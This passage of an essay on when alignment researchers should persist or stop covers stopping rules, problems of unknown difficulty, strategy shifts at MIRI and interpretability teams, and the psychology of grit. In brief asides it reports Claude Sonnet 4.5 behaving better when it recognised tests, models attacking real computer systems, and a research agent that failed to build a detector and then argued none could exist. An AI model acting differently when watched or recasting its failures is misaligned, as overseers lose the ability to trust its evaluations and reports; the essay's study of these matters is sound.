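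*Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games* (Hörner, Klein and Rady, 2019) compares a player experimenting alone with a planner who counts the benefits to everyone. The planner stops at a lower credence than the lone player does. Suppose Ines's method would be worth 100 to each of three laboratories. If her laboratory pays for the work and counts only its own benefit, it will stop after 6.6 years. If it counts all three benefits, V is 300 and the work should continue for 10.3 years.

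Players can sometimes solve this problem by threatening to stop their own experiments if anyone shirks. Hörner and colleagues show that these threats work well when news arrives in small steps. They work less well when a single success proves that the risky option is good, because everyone then wants to use it, even if someone shirked earlier. Ines's breakthrough would be a success of this kind.

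### When nobody knows how hard the problem is

Ines may be able to guess how quickly a viable method would produce results, but guessing how long alignment as a whole will take is much harder. Owen Cotton-Barratt proposes a rough model for such cases in the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*. He defines a problem's difficulty as the total work needed to solve it, and assumes that people don't know this amount even to within a factor of ten.

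The simplest way to represent that ignorance is a log-uniform distribution, which gives equal probability to each tenfold range. If the difficulty of alignment is log-uniform from 1 to 10,000 researcher-years, there is a 25 percent chance that it lies between 1 and 10, the same chance that it lies between 10 and 100, and so on. If x is the lowest possible difficulty and y the highest, then

chance of success within z researcher-years = log(z/x) / log(y/x)

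The first 100 researcher-years have a 50 percent chance of solving the problem. If they fail, the difficulty must lie between 100 and 10,000 researcher-years, and the chance that the next 100 succeed is log(2)/log(100), or about 15 percent. If the first 1,000 fail, the next 100 have about a 4 percent chance, but the next 1,000 have a 30 percent chance.

Cotton-Barratt also considers a Pareto distribution, under which one more researcher-year after z failures has an α/z chance of solving the problem, where α is a constant. On this model, a long record of failure is less discouraging than it is for a single method, and the stakes have a greater effect on how long to persist. If each researcher-year costs c, people should continue until z reaches αV/c. Making the stakes V ten times as high would therefore justify ten times as much work in total, whereas for Ines's method it justified about eight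 more years.

The 15 percent figure depends heavily on the model's assumptions. It would be 7.5 percent if the upper limit were a million researcher-years instead of 10,000. The model also assumes that the problem has a solution and that people would recognise it. For problems that may be impossible, Cotton-Barratt advises estimating the chance that they are possible and multiplying the model's result by it. Suppose Ines began with a credence of 0.5 that alignment is possible at all. After 100 researcher-years of failure, that credence should fall to one third, and the chance of success in the next 100 would be 5 percent.

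A failed experiment may show that Ines's method is bad or that alignment is hard, and she may not be able to tell which. In *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (2026), Nicholas Wu, an economist at Microsoft Research, models someone in this position. The solver can spend resources to come up with new approaches, which may or may not be viable, and viable approaches succeed faster if the problem is easy. If the solver knows how hard the problem is, the best plan is to give each approach a fixed amount of work, then abandon it for good.

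If the problem's difficulty is unknown, the solver should sometimes go back to approaches that have already failed. In one of Wu's examples, a new approach has a 75 percent chance of being viable, the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard, and viable approaches succeed twice as fast if the problem is easy. The solver works on one approach for 1.06 units of time and then on another for the same amount of time.

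By the time both approaches have failed, the solver's credence that the problem is hard should have risen from 50 to 69 percent. This makes the first approach's failure weaker evidence against it, so the credence that it is viable should have risen from 41 to 43 percent while the solver worked on the second. Looking for a third idea is also less attractive than before, because it would face the same hard problem. So the solver goes back and divides the time between the two old approaches until time 2.25, and only then looks for a third.

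Wu also shows that if hard problems are just slow to solve, the solver should never stop looking for new approaches, but if they are impossible, the solver should try only up to some maximum number. Delay is the only downside of work in this model, so Ines can't use it to decide when to leave the field. But it gives her a reason to keep good records of the methods she drops.

### Deadlines, alternatives and sunk costs

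Alignment researchers also have to consider when somebody will build superintelligence. Ines's method has a 20 percent chance of being viable and a rate of 0.3. Suppose a colleague's theoretical programme has a 50 percent chance of being viable but a rate of 0.05. Given thirty years, the programme is more likely to succeed, with a 39 percent chance compared with 20 percent for Ines's method. Given three years, its chance falls to 7 percent, below the 12 percent for Ines's method.

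If the colleague learns that superintelligence will probably arrive soon, she should lower her estimate of the chance that her theory succeeds *in time*, but not her credence that the theory is viable, because the news has no bearing on that. Short timelines can therefore be an excellent reason to drop an approach without being evidence that it is flawed.

A breakthrough may also take time to reach the companies that need it. Suppose it takes two years to put Ines's method into use and superintelligence arrives at a rate of 0.2 per year. A breakthrough then has a 67 percent chance of being in use before superintelligence, which reduces its expected value from 100 to 67. She should therefore stop after 5.2 years instead of 6.6.

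So far, the stopping rule has assumed that the alternative to continuing is worth nothing. Suppose Ines thinks of another method, with a 10 percent chance of being viable and the same rate, cost and value. After 2.7 years of failure, her credence that her original method is viable will also have fallen to 10 percent. If switching is free, she should divide her time between the two.

Switching usually has a starting cost, since she might have to learn a new technique or build new tools. On its own, the new method is worth about 3.2 after subtracting the cost of working on it. If starting it costs 4, she should stay with the original method until year 6.6 and never start the new one. Wu likewise finds that people should spend longer on each approach when new ones cost more. But he also shows that someone who must share the reward for success with an investor will spend too long on each approach,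 and a laboratory funded by grants may have a similar incentive.

In the stopping rule, the years Ines has already worked on her method count only as evidence against continuing. The time and money she has spent are gone whether she continues or not. People are often tempted to go on so as not to waste what they have spent, which is the sunk cost fallacy.

Past work can still affect the decision by changing what future work would cost or achieve. If Ines has spent five years building tools that halve the cost of further experiments, she should continue until year 9.0. If those years have given her only a sense of having invested a lot, she should still stop at year 6.6.

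AI systems that do research also have trouble dropping a failing approach. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two projects in which agents reran experiments and added checks in response to criticism. AI reviews of their work remained negative, but neither agent abandoned its approach and started again. One of them failed to build a detector and then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. This may be partly because the experimenters required a paper, but the agents had the tools to start again with helpers that knew nothing of the earlier attempts.

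Researchers can guard against persisting too long by deciding before they start when they will stop. Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team recommends this in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team tries to get good evidence within two weeks on whether a direction is working, and drops it if there are no promising signs. It advises talking to someone outside the project when the time is up, and extending exploratory work at most once if there is still no concrete task to test it on. The team acknowledges that some research, such as developing new model architectures, needs longer. It has the impression that many researchers persist too long with unproductive ideas and that few give up too early.

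### MIRI's turn to policy

MIRI announced in its 2024 strategy update that policy and communications would probably take priority over research, because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction.

That judgement is about solving alignment before a deadline, and it leaves open whether researchers could solve it with more time. MIRI wanted governments to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood it much better. It continued some technical research but had become more doubtful that this work would succeed unless policy gave the field more time.

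MIRI's other reason was that the alternative, persuading governments to act, had become more promising. After the release of ChatGPT, policymakers and the public were discussing extinction much more, and MIRI saw a "glimmer of hope" that governments would act. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) cites both more pessimism about solving alignment in time and relatively more hope for international agreements. The second reason is evidence about persuading governments, and it bears on alignment only because a halt would give researchers more time.

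Either reason could have justified the change under the stopping rule, and MIRI doesn't say how much each contributed. Someone who thought alignment was no less tractable than before could still have moved to policy because governments had started to listen.

One reader of the strategy update objected that MIRI would probably fail to influence politics but would discourage people from doing technical research. If that happened, the update would itself make alignment less likely to succeed. An organisation can reduce this risk by stating which of its reasons concern the problem and which concern its own opportunities.

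### Two turns in interpretability research

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal parts produce its behaviour. In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up its goal of near-complete reverse-engineering of networks. It now chooses problems that matter for making advanced AI go well and uses whatever method works.

Some of the team's reasons are evidence about tractability. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, secondary networks that break a model's internal activity into parts people can interpret. It had predicted that classifiers built from these parts would cope better with unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. The autoencoders also worked poorly for making models forget information. They did help researchers discover unexpected things inside models, but the team reduced its work on them because they didn't seem useful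 enough to justify so much investment.

The team thinks it could have reached this conclusion sooner. For months it measured how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed a model's activity, but it didn't know how much accuracy would be enough for any practical purpose. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* therefore recommends "proxy tasks", concrete tests whose results would change a researcher's mind about progress towards the real goal.

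A good test can replace years of waiting. Suppose Ines's method would pass a certain test 80 percent of the time if it were viable and 20 percent of the time if it weren't. Failing the test divides the odds of viability by four, which lowers her estimate from 20 percent to about 6 percent. At a rate of 0.3 per year, 4.6 years without a breakthrough would have the same effect.

Other reasons for the change were practical. Google DeepMind points out that more capable models have made it possible to study new questions experimentally. The team also thinks advanced AI may arrive fairly soon, and it wants to work where its skills give it an advantage.

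The DeepMind team's main example of useful work comes from Anthropic. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the measured rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0 percent, partly because the model had become better at recognising tests. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with that recognition, the rate rose to about 8 percent. This shows that partial understanding can be valuable now. Complete understanding may still be possible, and the DeepMind team says it can't rule out that more ambitious goals would succeed with enough time and investment.

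One reader objected that asking how each project will have an impact steers people away from the most important discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world. In terms of the model, the reader thinks V for basic science is so large, and so hard to foresee, that researchers should tolerate many more years of failure. The team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but it expects that too many will, because they find that kind of work appealing.

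Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (2026) writes that the team's main goal used to be to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks, but that it now focuses more on research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

Most of the reasons Lindsey gives are practical. Anthropic needs interpretability to catch misaligned behaviour in training and deployment, and to find out why its models have, for example, attacked real computer systems. Models are also doing more of their reasoning without writing it down, which increases developers' need for tools that look inside them. These facts make quick results more valuable, but they would hold even if full understanding were only five years away.

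Lindsey also reports that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text is going well. The team already uses these translation tools in its monitors, although they aren't reliable enough to be the main line of defence. The team's credence that full understanding will come soon may well have fallen. But outsiders shouldn't lower theirs by much just because a leading team has moved on, since much of the case for moving on would have been the same if the old programme had been going better.

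Some recent evidence favours the ambitious programme. Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders largely because they thought networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, which would make studying the neurons directly hopeless. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that the field misread the evidence for this. In a well-known image model, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same training data and model size, 99 to 100 percent of them were. Cammarata calls his view a working hypothesis.

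Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested whether individual neurons in language models are useful for safety. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. This is encouraging for a method that needs no extra training.

If Cammarata is right, some of the disappointing results may show that autoencoders were a poor approach, rather than that understanding networks is too hard. That would be a reason to reopen the ambitious programme. Similarly, new evidence could give Ines a reason to return to a method she had dropped. If she stopped when her credence in it had fallen to 3.3 percent, and a new result raised it to 10 percent, the method would be worth up to another 3.9 years of work.

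## Can people keep working without believing they will succeed?

Ines can use a stopping rule to decide whether another year on her method is worthwhile, but the rule can't make her do the work. She thinks the field will probably fail, and she still has to design careful experiments every week for years. On the separation view, she can reasonably do this without believing in success, but whether people actually can is a question about human psychology.

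### Why people quit

Morton and Paul (2019), in *Grit*, give the strongest reason to doubt that people can keep working without believing they will succeed. Grit is the capacity to persevere with difficult long-term goals. Morton and Paul think willpower, the strength to resist temptation, is only part of it. Temptation and frustration pass, so someone who gives in to them one week can return to the goal the next. But a graduate student who leaves academia after a series of rejections doesn't return, and neither does an athlete who switches to coaching after another hamstring injury. In many cases like these, the person values the goal as much as ever but has lost confidence that more effort will achieve it.

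Rejections are painful, but they are also evidence about a writer's chances. Most successful novelists receive many, but so do far more people who never succeed, so a writer who becomes less confident after the tenth rejection is responding sensibly.

Losing confidence can make quitting look like the best choice. Suppose a student values an academic career at 10 and has a 60 percent chance of getting one. She values a legal career at 6 and has a 90 percent chance of getting one. The expected value is 6 for academia and 5.4 for law. If a few rejections lower her chance in academia to 50 percent, its expected value falls to 5 and law becomes the better option. Someone who switched whenever this happened would rarely finish anything hard, because most hard projects go through periods when the prospects look poor.

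Losing confidence can also change what people value. The student may decide that scholarship was never very worthwhile, when she has only learned that she might not be good at it. This is known as "sour grapes". An alignment researcher could do the same by deciding after a bad year that the risks were exaggerated.

The student's calculation is less persuasive for alignment research, because solving alignment would be worth so much more than the alternatives. Suppose solving it is worth a million, Ines's work raises the chance of that by 0.1 percentage points, and the job in payments software is worth 5. Her research is then worth 1,000 in expectation. If a bad year halves her estimate of her contribution, her research is still worth 500. Morton and Paul accept that someone who values one goal far above all the alternatives can get a lot of bad news without having a reason to quit. But few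 people feel the difference between 500 and 5 as strongly as they feel a failed experiment, so Ines might lose heart even though her reasons for continuing are as good as before.

### How much inertia is rational?

Morton and Paul don't recommend believing in success because the belief is useful. They assume, with Kelly and Shah, that practical considerations can't be grounds for a belief. Instead, they let practical considerations influence the *evidential threshold*, which is how strong new evidence has to be before a person revises a belief. They argue as follows:

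1. People have background policies, which they rarely think about, for how readily they revise their beliefs.
2. Epistemic aims such as accuracy rule out some of these policies but often leave several permissible ones, especially for beliefs about distant and uncertain outcomes.
3. Among the permissible policies, a person has reason to use the one that best serves their practical goals.
4. For someone committed to a difficult goal, this will often be a policy with a higher threshold, because it protects them from despairing too early.

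For example, a student who is still choosing between English, physics and political science might reasonably rule out English after one disastrous paper. Once she has committed to physics, she should require much stronger evidence than one bad exam before deciding that she isn't good enough. She still uses the exam to decide what to study next, and she keeps track of how such results add up. If the bad results continue, she will eventually lower her expectations sharply.

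Suppose Ines's credence is 10 percent and each failed experiment is weak evidence that should reduce the odds of success by a fifth. An impartial observer would lower the estimate to 8.2 percent after the first failure, then to 6.6, 5.4 and 4.4 percent after the next three. If Ines waits until the evidence has at least halved the odds, she stays at 10 percent through three failures and drops to 4.4 percent after the fourth.

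After the third failure, Ines would still be telling people 10 percent when the evidence supported 5.4. Morton and Paul prefer to state their theory in terms of outright belief and don't work out the details for credences. They also rely on the claim that the same evidence can permit different responses, which many philosophers reject. If Ines's evidence permits any estimate between 5 and 10 percent, staying at 10 for a practical reason would be a small exception to the rule that only evidence may set her credence. If it supports a single figure, failing to update to that figure is a mistake.

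Even the exception wouldn't give Ines much optimism. Morton and Paul say that committing to a goal doesn't change the significance of evidence a person already has. An adult who has tried many times and never run a mile in under ten minutes can't resolve to become a world-class runner and then demand stronger proof that it won't happen. Similarly, joining the field can at most slow the decline of Ines's confidence from 10 percent, not raise it to 60.

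Morton and Paul also say that people can sincerely commit to a goal with fairly low expectations, as long as they believe success is possible. This contradicts the first claim in the optimism dilemma, that sustained work requires believing success is likely. They show instead that *losing* confidence is dangerous, and someone who starts out 10 percent confident of success has less confidence to lose.

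Ines could get some of the same protection by lowering her credence after each failure but deciding whether to continue only at six-month reviews. This would keep her from quitting after a bad week, and it wouldn't distort her estimate. Morton and Paul object to plans that people refuse to reconsider, but regular reviews avoid that problem. Their remaining worry is that even a temporary belief that the prospects are dim can make the work feel futile, and a review that is months away may not help much.

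How long it is rational to persevere also depends on how much harm failure would do. Morton and Paul repeat an anecdote from the psychologist Claude Steele about students struggling with organic chemistry at Princeton. Advisers suggested dropping the course and retaking it later or elsewhere. Most white and Asian students readily agreed, but Black students more often persisted, and many got low grades that endangered their chances of getting into medical school. People with little money or support may need to stay more sensitive to signs that they are failing, because a small setback can do them great harm. A researcher living on a one-year grant may therefore be right to quit when a colleague with a permanent job should carry on.

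### Is success up to the researcher?

Berislav Marušić takes a more radical view of commitment in his 2015 book *Evidence and Agency*. As Morton and Paul describe it, he argues that people who sincerely resolve to do something that is up to them should believe they will do it, even if there is substantial evidence that they might not. For example, many people who resolve to run a marathon never finish one. On his view, someone who resolves to run one should treat this as a sign of how hard it is, and so as a reason to train well or perhaps not to try, but shouldn't use it to predict their own failure.

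On this account, something is up to us if we won't fail as long as we try and keep trying. Morton and Paul reply that goals requiring grit rarely meet this condition. A new PhD student doesn't know whether continued effort will be enough, and her doubt is sincere.

In *No Grit without Freedom*, Marušić (2022) compares a graduate student who keeps trying to publish in a leading journal with a gambler who keeps trying to win the jackpot on a slot machine. Even if their odds are similar, the student's persistence can easily be rational, while the gambler's looks like a clear case of irrationality. Marušić thinks this is because the outcome is partly up to the student, whereas the gambler has no influence once the coin is in the slot.

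He also raises two problems for evidential thresholds. Suppose that before joining the field, Ines judged that four failed experiments would bring her estimate down to 4.4 percent. If she now uses a higher threshold and keeps her estimate at 10 percent after four failures, she has to reject her earlier judgement, though she has learned nothing that shows it was wrong. If she keeps the earlier judgement, she can be gritty only about evidence she didn't consider in advance. People would then have more room for grit if they thought less about a project before committing to it.

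The other problem arises when a bookmaker asks Ines why she expects to succeed where others have failed. On Morton and Paul's theory, the true explanation is partly that her commitment gives her a reason to guard against despair. But she can't offer this as a reason to think she will succeed, so it's hard for her to see her confidence as rational.

Marušić's solution is that people who are acting face a practical question, "What shall I do?", that observers don't. To the extent that the outcome is up to them, they answer it by deciding rather than predicting. They treat setbacks as difficulties and look for creative ways around them. He suggests that this may be easier in a community that shares their outlook.

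It isn't clear that the student's freedom justifies a different forecast, though. If her efforts improve her chances, an observer who knows how hard she works can take that into account too. Even if it does, Ines has very little control over the future of alignment. If her work raises the field's chance of success from 10 to 10.1 percent, nearly all of the outcome depends on other people and on how hard the problem is, and Ines has to predict those things as anyone else would.

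Whether she sticks with her research for two years is much more up to her. Suppose four in ten people in her position leave within that time. If Marušić is right, she can still resolve to stay and believe that she will, while thinking that alignment will probably fail. Her resolution requires a belief about what she will do, not about how her work will turn out.

### What optimism did in experiments

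Many people believe that optimism improves performance. Tenney, Logg and Moore (2015), in *(Too) Optimistic About Optimism*, tested this by giving people false feedback. In one experiment, 102 people guessed the ages of strangers in photographs. After a practice round, the researchers told a random half that they would probably get 70 percent right on the real test and told the others 30 percent. The first group then expected to get 66 percent right and the second 44 percent, but the two groups scored almost the same.

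A separate group of observers learned how the researchers had formed the two groups and could earn a bonus for predicting their scores accurately. They predicted a large difference. The researchers found the same pattern with mathematics tests and *Where's Waldo?* puzzles, in which people search a crowded picture for one small character.

| Task | People tested | Score after high feedback | Score after low feedback | Lead observers predicted for the high group |
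|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing ages | 102 | 42.7% | 39.4% | 14 points |
| Mathematics, online | 203 | 45.3% | 44.0% | 12 points |
| Mathematics, in person | 109 | 54.4% | 54.0% | 29 points |
| Mathematics, online, with a third group given no feedback | 301 | 38.4% | 45.0% | 15 points |
| Finding Waldo | 310 | 5.6 of 12 | 5.3 of 12 | 2.1 of 12 |

The in-person mathematics test was the researchers' own replication, with students who hadn't chosen to take a survey about mathematics. In the experiment with three groups, the people with low expectations did best, but the difference was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. In the other rows, the optimistic groups' small advantages could easily be due to chance. The experiments can't rule out a real benefit of a few points, but a benefit as large as the observers expected is unlikely.

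Optimism did affect persistence. People could give up on a Waldo puzzle at any time, and those with high expectations searched for 15.0 minutes in total, compared with 12.4 for those with low expectations. The optimistic group also found about 5 percent more Waldos. The experiment had no neutral group, so it doesn't show whether good news kept people going or bad news made them stop early.

According to the dilemma's first claim, sustained work requires believing in success. The discouraged searchers still worked for 83 percent as long as the optimists, which suggests that optimism prolongs work but isn't required for it. But 15 minutes of looking for Waldo is very different from ten years of alignment research, over which a small effect might accumulate or people might get used to poor odds. The feedback was also about people's own skill, and Ines could be confident in hers while doubting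 that anyone can solve the problem in time.

A later study tested persistence by giving people a false sense of control. Studer, Geniole and colleagues (2020), in *Inducing illusory control ensures persistence when rewards fade*, asked 70 adults to light a bulb by pressing one of two buttons. The buttons had no effect, and the bulb lit up in 70, 50 or 30 percent of trials, depending on the group. People who saw it light up more often felt more in control. All the groups then played for money, with the bulb lighting up in 50 percent of trials and the rewards gradually shrinking from 10 cents to 1. They could play up to 200 trials and stop whenever they wanted. The 70, 50 and 30 percent groups completed an average of 169, 159 and 148 trials, and people who felt more in control continued for longer.

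In a second experiment, 99 men competed for money against a fictitious opponent in a game that the researchers had rigged against them. Those who had earlier seen the bulb light up in 75 percent of trials stayed an estimated 18 rounds longer than those who had seen it light up in 25 percent. They also tended to finish with less money, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Their ratings of their own control didn't explain why they stayed, so their earlier successes may have encouraged them in some other way.

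Studer and colleagues hope similar methods could help patients keep up their exercises after a stroke, when more practice is usually good. But their second experiment shows the risk for research, because the people with the most encouraging history stayed longer in a game they should have left.

If optimism mainly makes people work longer on a project, it is useful only when the project deserves more time. For example, a false belief that keeps Ines working for a fifth longer would help while her method was still promising, but once it no longer was, the belief would only delay her next project.

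People may already separate optimism from forecasting to some extent. Miller (2021), in *Do People Prescribe Optimism, Overoptimism, or Neither?*, asked 331 students to advise characters who were waiting to hear about an award, an operation or an investment. On average, the students recommended mild optimism when asked whether to be optimistic or pessimistic, but a slight *under*estimate when asked how to estimate the likelihood of success. Further studies found that people also recommended feeling and thinking optimistically. These findings cover only what people advise, but the advice is close to what Ines should do according to the separation view.

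### Hope and acceptance

Perhaps an attitude other than belief in success could keep Ines going. Philosophers have proposed hope and acceptance. To accept a claim is to treat it as true when deciding what to do. Morton and Paul call such proposals "two sets of books", because a person would have beliefs that follow the evidence and a second set of attitudes that governs whether they persist.

They doubt that this works. It sounds nearly contradictory to say that you are hopeful of succeeding although there is very little hope. Acceptance also seems to make most sense as a precaution. Someone who believes a tall ladder is safe may still act as if it isn't, because a fall would be so bad. Accepting that you will probably become a celebrated novelist, while believing that you almost certainly won't, is more like climbing a ladder you think is broken, because you lose years of your life if you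 fail.

They acknowledge in a footnote that accepting an unlikely claim might be rational if being right would bring an even greater benefit. They set this aside because it would apply only when someone values success far more than any alternative. Many alignment researchers see themselves in that situation, though it would be unusual for a novelist.

Ines may not need to act as though success were likely. She can justify her work with her 10 percent estimate, because the expected value is high enough. Acting on a higher estimate would only distort her other decisions, such as whether to save time for a backup plan.

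Hope is also less paradoxical if it means wanting something and seeing it as a real possibility. A patient can hope for a remission that happens in one case out of ten without misjudging the odds or acting as if recovery were likely. This is close to the attitude of Ladish, who is motivated by how good the future could be.

Morton and Paul think hope is easiest to justify when there are no good alternatives, as for someone with a serious illness or an unjust prison sentence. Humanity may be in that position if companies are going to build superintelligence whatever happens. But Ines isn't, because she can take the payments job. Her hope for humanity may explain why she cares, but it doesn't settle whether *she* should do the work.

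### Endorsement as a working commitment

Fleisher's notion of endorsement is the most detailed proposal for a commitment without belief. His example in *Rational Endorsement* is Ellie, an entomologist who studies a brightly coloured moth. Most of her colleagues think the colours warn predators that the moth is toxic, and Ellie agrees that this is the more likely explanation. But she takes up a rival theory, that the moths use the colours to signal to one another, because hardly anyone is working on it. She defends it in print and sometimes asserts that it is true, though outside work she admits that she doesn't believe it.

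According to the latest version of the account, which Fleisher gives in *A Defense of Endorsement*, a researcher who endorses a claim typically:

1. is disposed to assert it, or otherwise express commitment to it;
2. feels obliged to defend it;
3. uses it as a premise in further reasoning;
4. bases part of their research programme on it;
5. stays committed to it when contrary evidence appears;
6. doesn't know that it is false;
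7. aims to promote successful inquiry by endorsing it.

The first five apply only within a particular field of research. Fleisher says people should go by their beliefs and credences when betting, engineering or advising on public policy.

Ines could endorse the claim that a weaker AI system can reliably supervise a stronger one. Her experiments don't depend on the forecast that researchers will solve alignment in time, so she doesn't need to endorse it.

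Elizabeth Jackson objects that this kind of commitment is spineless, as when a philosopher defends a theory in a lecture and admits over drinks afterwards to being only about 40 percent confident in it. Fleisher replies that belief is more fragile. If strong evidence against the theory appears, someone who works on it because they believe it must either give up the belief or hold it irrationally, while someone who endorses it without believing it can keep working on it as long as it is still worth testing.

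He adds that science sometimes needs this kind of courage. Barry Marshall risked his career on the bacterial theory of ulcers, and drank a broth of the bacteria to show that they cause stomach infections. In *Intellectual Courage and Inquisitive Reasons*, Fleisher says that taking a risk is courageous rather than reckless if the possible gain in knowledge is great enough to justify the danger. Risking death to answer a trivia question would be reckless. The evidence was against Marshall's theory, so the gain had to come partly from how much the field could learn by pursuing it.

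This answers Jackson's objection about whether an endorser has good reason to stay committed, but it doesn't show that endorsement will motivate a discouraged person to keep working. Fleisher says that endorsement helps to motivate researchers, but the experiments he cites are about groups reasoning better when their members disagree, not about individuals persisting longer. He also counts a researcher's enthusiasm for a theory as a reason to endorse it, so someone who has lost that enthusiasm has less reason to endorse the theory.

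An obligation might still indirectly help a researcher keep working. If Ines has promised to defend her method at a seminar on Thursday, she has a reason to come in on Monday that doesn't depend on how likely she thinks the method is to succeed. Obligations like this are a familiar way of getting through a bad month, though nobody in these debates offers evidence that they can sustain a career.

### When outsiders hear a forecast

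Endorsing a claim without believing it can also seem insincere, because people normally assert only what they believe. Fleisher replies that assertions play two roles in research. When Ines reports that her monitor caught 70 percent of attacks, she expects people to take her word for it, so she should believe it. When she says at a workshop that weak systems can supervise strong ones, she expects people to debate the claim. Everyone there knows that people defend positions they aren't sure of, so she isn't deceiving anyone even if she doesn't believe it.

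On this account, sincerity means not intending to deceive or misrepresent oneself, and it doesn't always require belief. Someone who tells a guest to go home but secretly wants them to stay is insincere, even if they believe the guest will leave.

This defence depends on the audience knowing the convention, and Fleisher accepts that some audiences may not. He proposes that researchers explain the difference more widely and manage their contexts more carefully. He thinks the benefits of vigorous debate outweigh occasional confusion.

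That may be a reasonable trade-off in entomology, where little harm is done if a journalist thinks Ellie is sure about her moths. Alignment researchers find it harder to separate their audiences, because officials and company executives read the same posts and papers as other researchers. The same person may also defend a method and advise on a release on the same day.

Suppose a regulator is deciding whether to require a backup safety system that costs 5 and would prevent a loss of 40 if Ines's method failed. If the method has a 10 percent chance of working, the backup saves 36 in expectation and is worth having. But the regulator has heard Ines say that her method will work, and takes this to mean a 90 percent chance. The backup then seems to save only 4, so the regulator doesn't require it. The result is the same as if Ines had deceived herself, even though she hasn't lied or changed her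 estimate.

She can prevent this by stating her credence whenever her audience might act on it: "I'm defending this method because it deserves a proper test, and I think there is about a 10 percent chance that it works." This may make her advocacy less rousing, and she could lose funding if funders prefer people who sound certain. Her colleagues would then have a reason to leave the number out.

### What researchers say about themselves

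Alignment researchers have disagreed publicly about motivation since at least 2022, when Yudkowsky's "Death with Dignity" proposed measuring progress in "dignity points", or gains in the log-odds of survival. Ladish criticized the post, and Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, argued that year against using dignity points as motivation.

More recent accounts are also mixed. Leike and Garriga-Alonso are both optimistic, but Leike is still working on the problem and Garriga-Alonso quit. Halberstadt supports work on current methods despite doubting that they will extend to superintelligence. All three were explaining their views and choices in public, not taking part in a study of morale.

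Accounts like these can show that some people work on alignment without expecting the whole effort to succeed, but not how common this is, because people who quit in despair are less likely to write such accounts.

A survey of current researchers would have a similar problem, because it would miss the people who had left. Suppose 200 people join the field, half of them expecting success and half expecting failure. Within five years, 40 of the optimists and 80 of the pessimists leave. A survey of the 80 people who remain would find 20 pessimists, who might all honestly say that low odds don't bother them. A reader could conclude that pessimism is harmless, when the pessimists were twice as likely to leave.

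The bias can also make researchers seem more pessimistic than they are. If optimists leave because they think the problem is nearly solved, a survey of those who remain will show a gloomier group than the one that joined. An online discussion about despair will attract people who are struggling, so it may exaggerate how many are.

A better study would ask people for their estimates when they join and follow them for several years, including those who leave. It would also ask separately about the chance of success, how much they value success, and how much energy they have for the work. Even then, someone who is burning out may give a lower estimate because of how they feel, so pessimism could be an early sign of quitting rather than its cause.

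## Can wishful thinking return through the choice of evidence?

On the separation view, only evidence may set Ines's credence, while practical reasons may decide which experiments she runs. But her choice of experiments affects what evidence she gets. A researcher who wanted to stay hopeful could ask only questions likely to have encouraging answers, then believe exactly what those answers seemed to support. She would appear to follow the rule about evidence, yet an observer could predict that she would end up too optimistic.

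Suppose Ines's team is testing whether its supervising model catches sabotage in code. Crude sabotage, such as deleting a log file, is easy to spot. Subtle sabotage, such as an error that appears only when two programs finish at the same moment, is hard to spot. The team tests the model on crude sabotage every week, because those tests go well and everyone works better after good news. After five weeks, the model has passed all five tests, but the team still doesn't know how well it catches subtle sabotage.

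How encouraging a passed test is depends on how often an unreliable model would pass it too. Suppose a reliable model passes a crude test 95 percent of the time and an unreliable one 80 percent, while the pass rates for a subtle test are 80 and 20 percent. Ines starts with a credence of 10 percent that the model is reliable. Five independent passes on crude tests should raise her credence to about 21 percent. If she forgot how easy the tests were and treated them as subtle, she would raise it to 99 percent.

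### When the researcher knows the search is biased

Parfit suggested that someone trying to believe in God could read books by believers and avoid books by atheists. Salow argues in *The Externalist’s Guide to Fishing for Compliments* that this can't work for people who keep in mind what they are doing. A juror who has heard the prosecution knows that the prosecutor picked the most incriminating facts. If the facts are about as strong as the juror expected, they are no reason to become more confident of the defendant's guilt, and weaker facts count in the defendant's favour.

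Ines likewise expects to pass a crude test. She has an 81.5 percent chance of passing, which should raise her estimate to 11.7 percent, and an 18.5 percent chance of failing, which should lower it to 2.7 percent. Weighted by their chances, these average exactly 10 percent, her starting estimate. She can't expect any choice of tests to raise her estimate as long as she allows for how she chose them. If she treats the crude test as a subtle one, a pass raises her estimate to 31 percent, and her expected estimate after the test is about 26 percent.

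Salow's claim is about evidence, so it doesn't rule out cruder ways of manipulating one's own beliefs. Someone could print the case for a claim in an attractive font and the case against it in Comic Sans. They could also ask a friend to tell them in a year that they are popular, and count on forgetting that they asked.

Salow admits that the juror example doesn't prove that a knowingly biased search is impossible. His formal argument assumes that people can always tell from their evidence what their evidence is, which many philosophers deny. Suppose a friend who knows whether you are popular paints a white wall red if you are, and shines a red light on it if you aren't. On some theories, looking at the painted wall gives you conclusive evidence that it is red, while looking at the lit wall leaves you knowing no more than before. You could then get evidence that you are popular, but never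 evidence that you aren't. Salow finds it absurd that this would work and takes it as a reason to reject those theories.

Even if he is right, Ines has some control over where her estimate ends up. She could keep testing until it reached 60 percent and then stop. Her possible estimates have to average 10 percent, so she has at most a one in six chance of ever getting there, and otherwise she will probably end up lower than she began. She could also avoid the subtle test, which she has a 74 percent chance of failing. Failing would bring her estimate down to 2.7 percent, but without the test she can stay at 10 percent, which is what her evidence supports.

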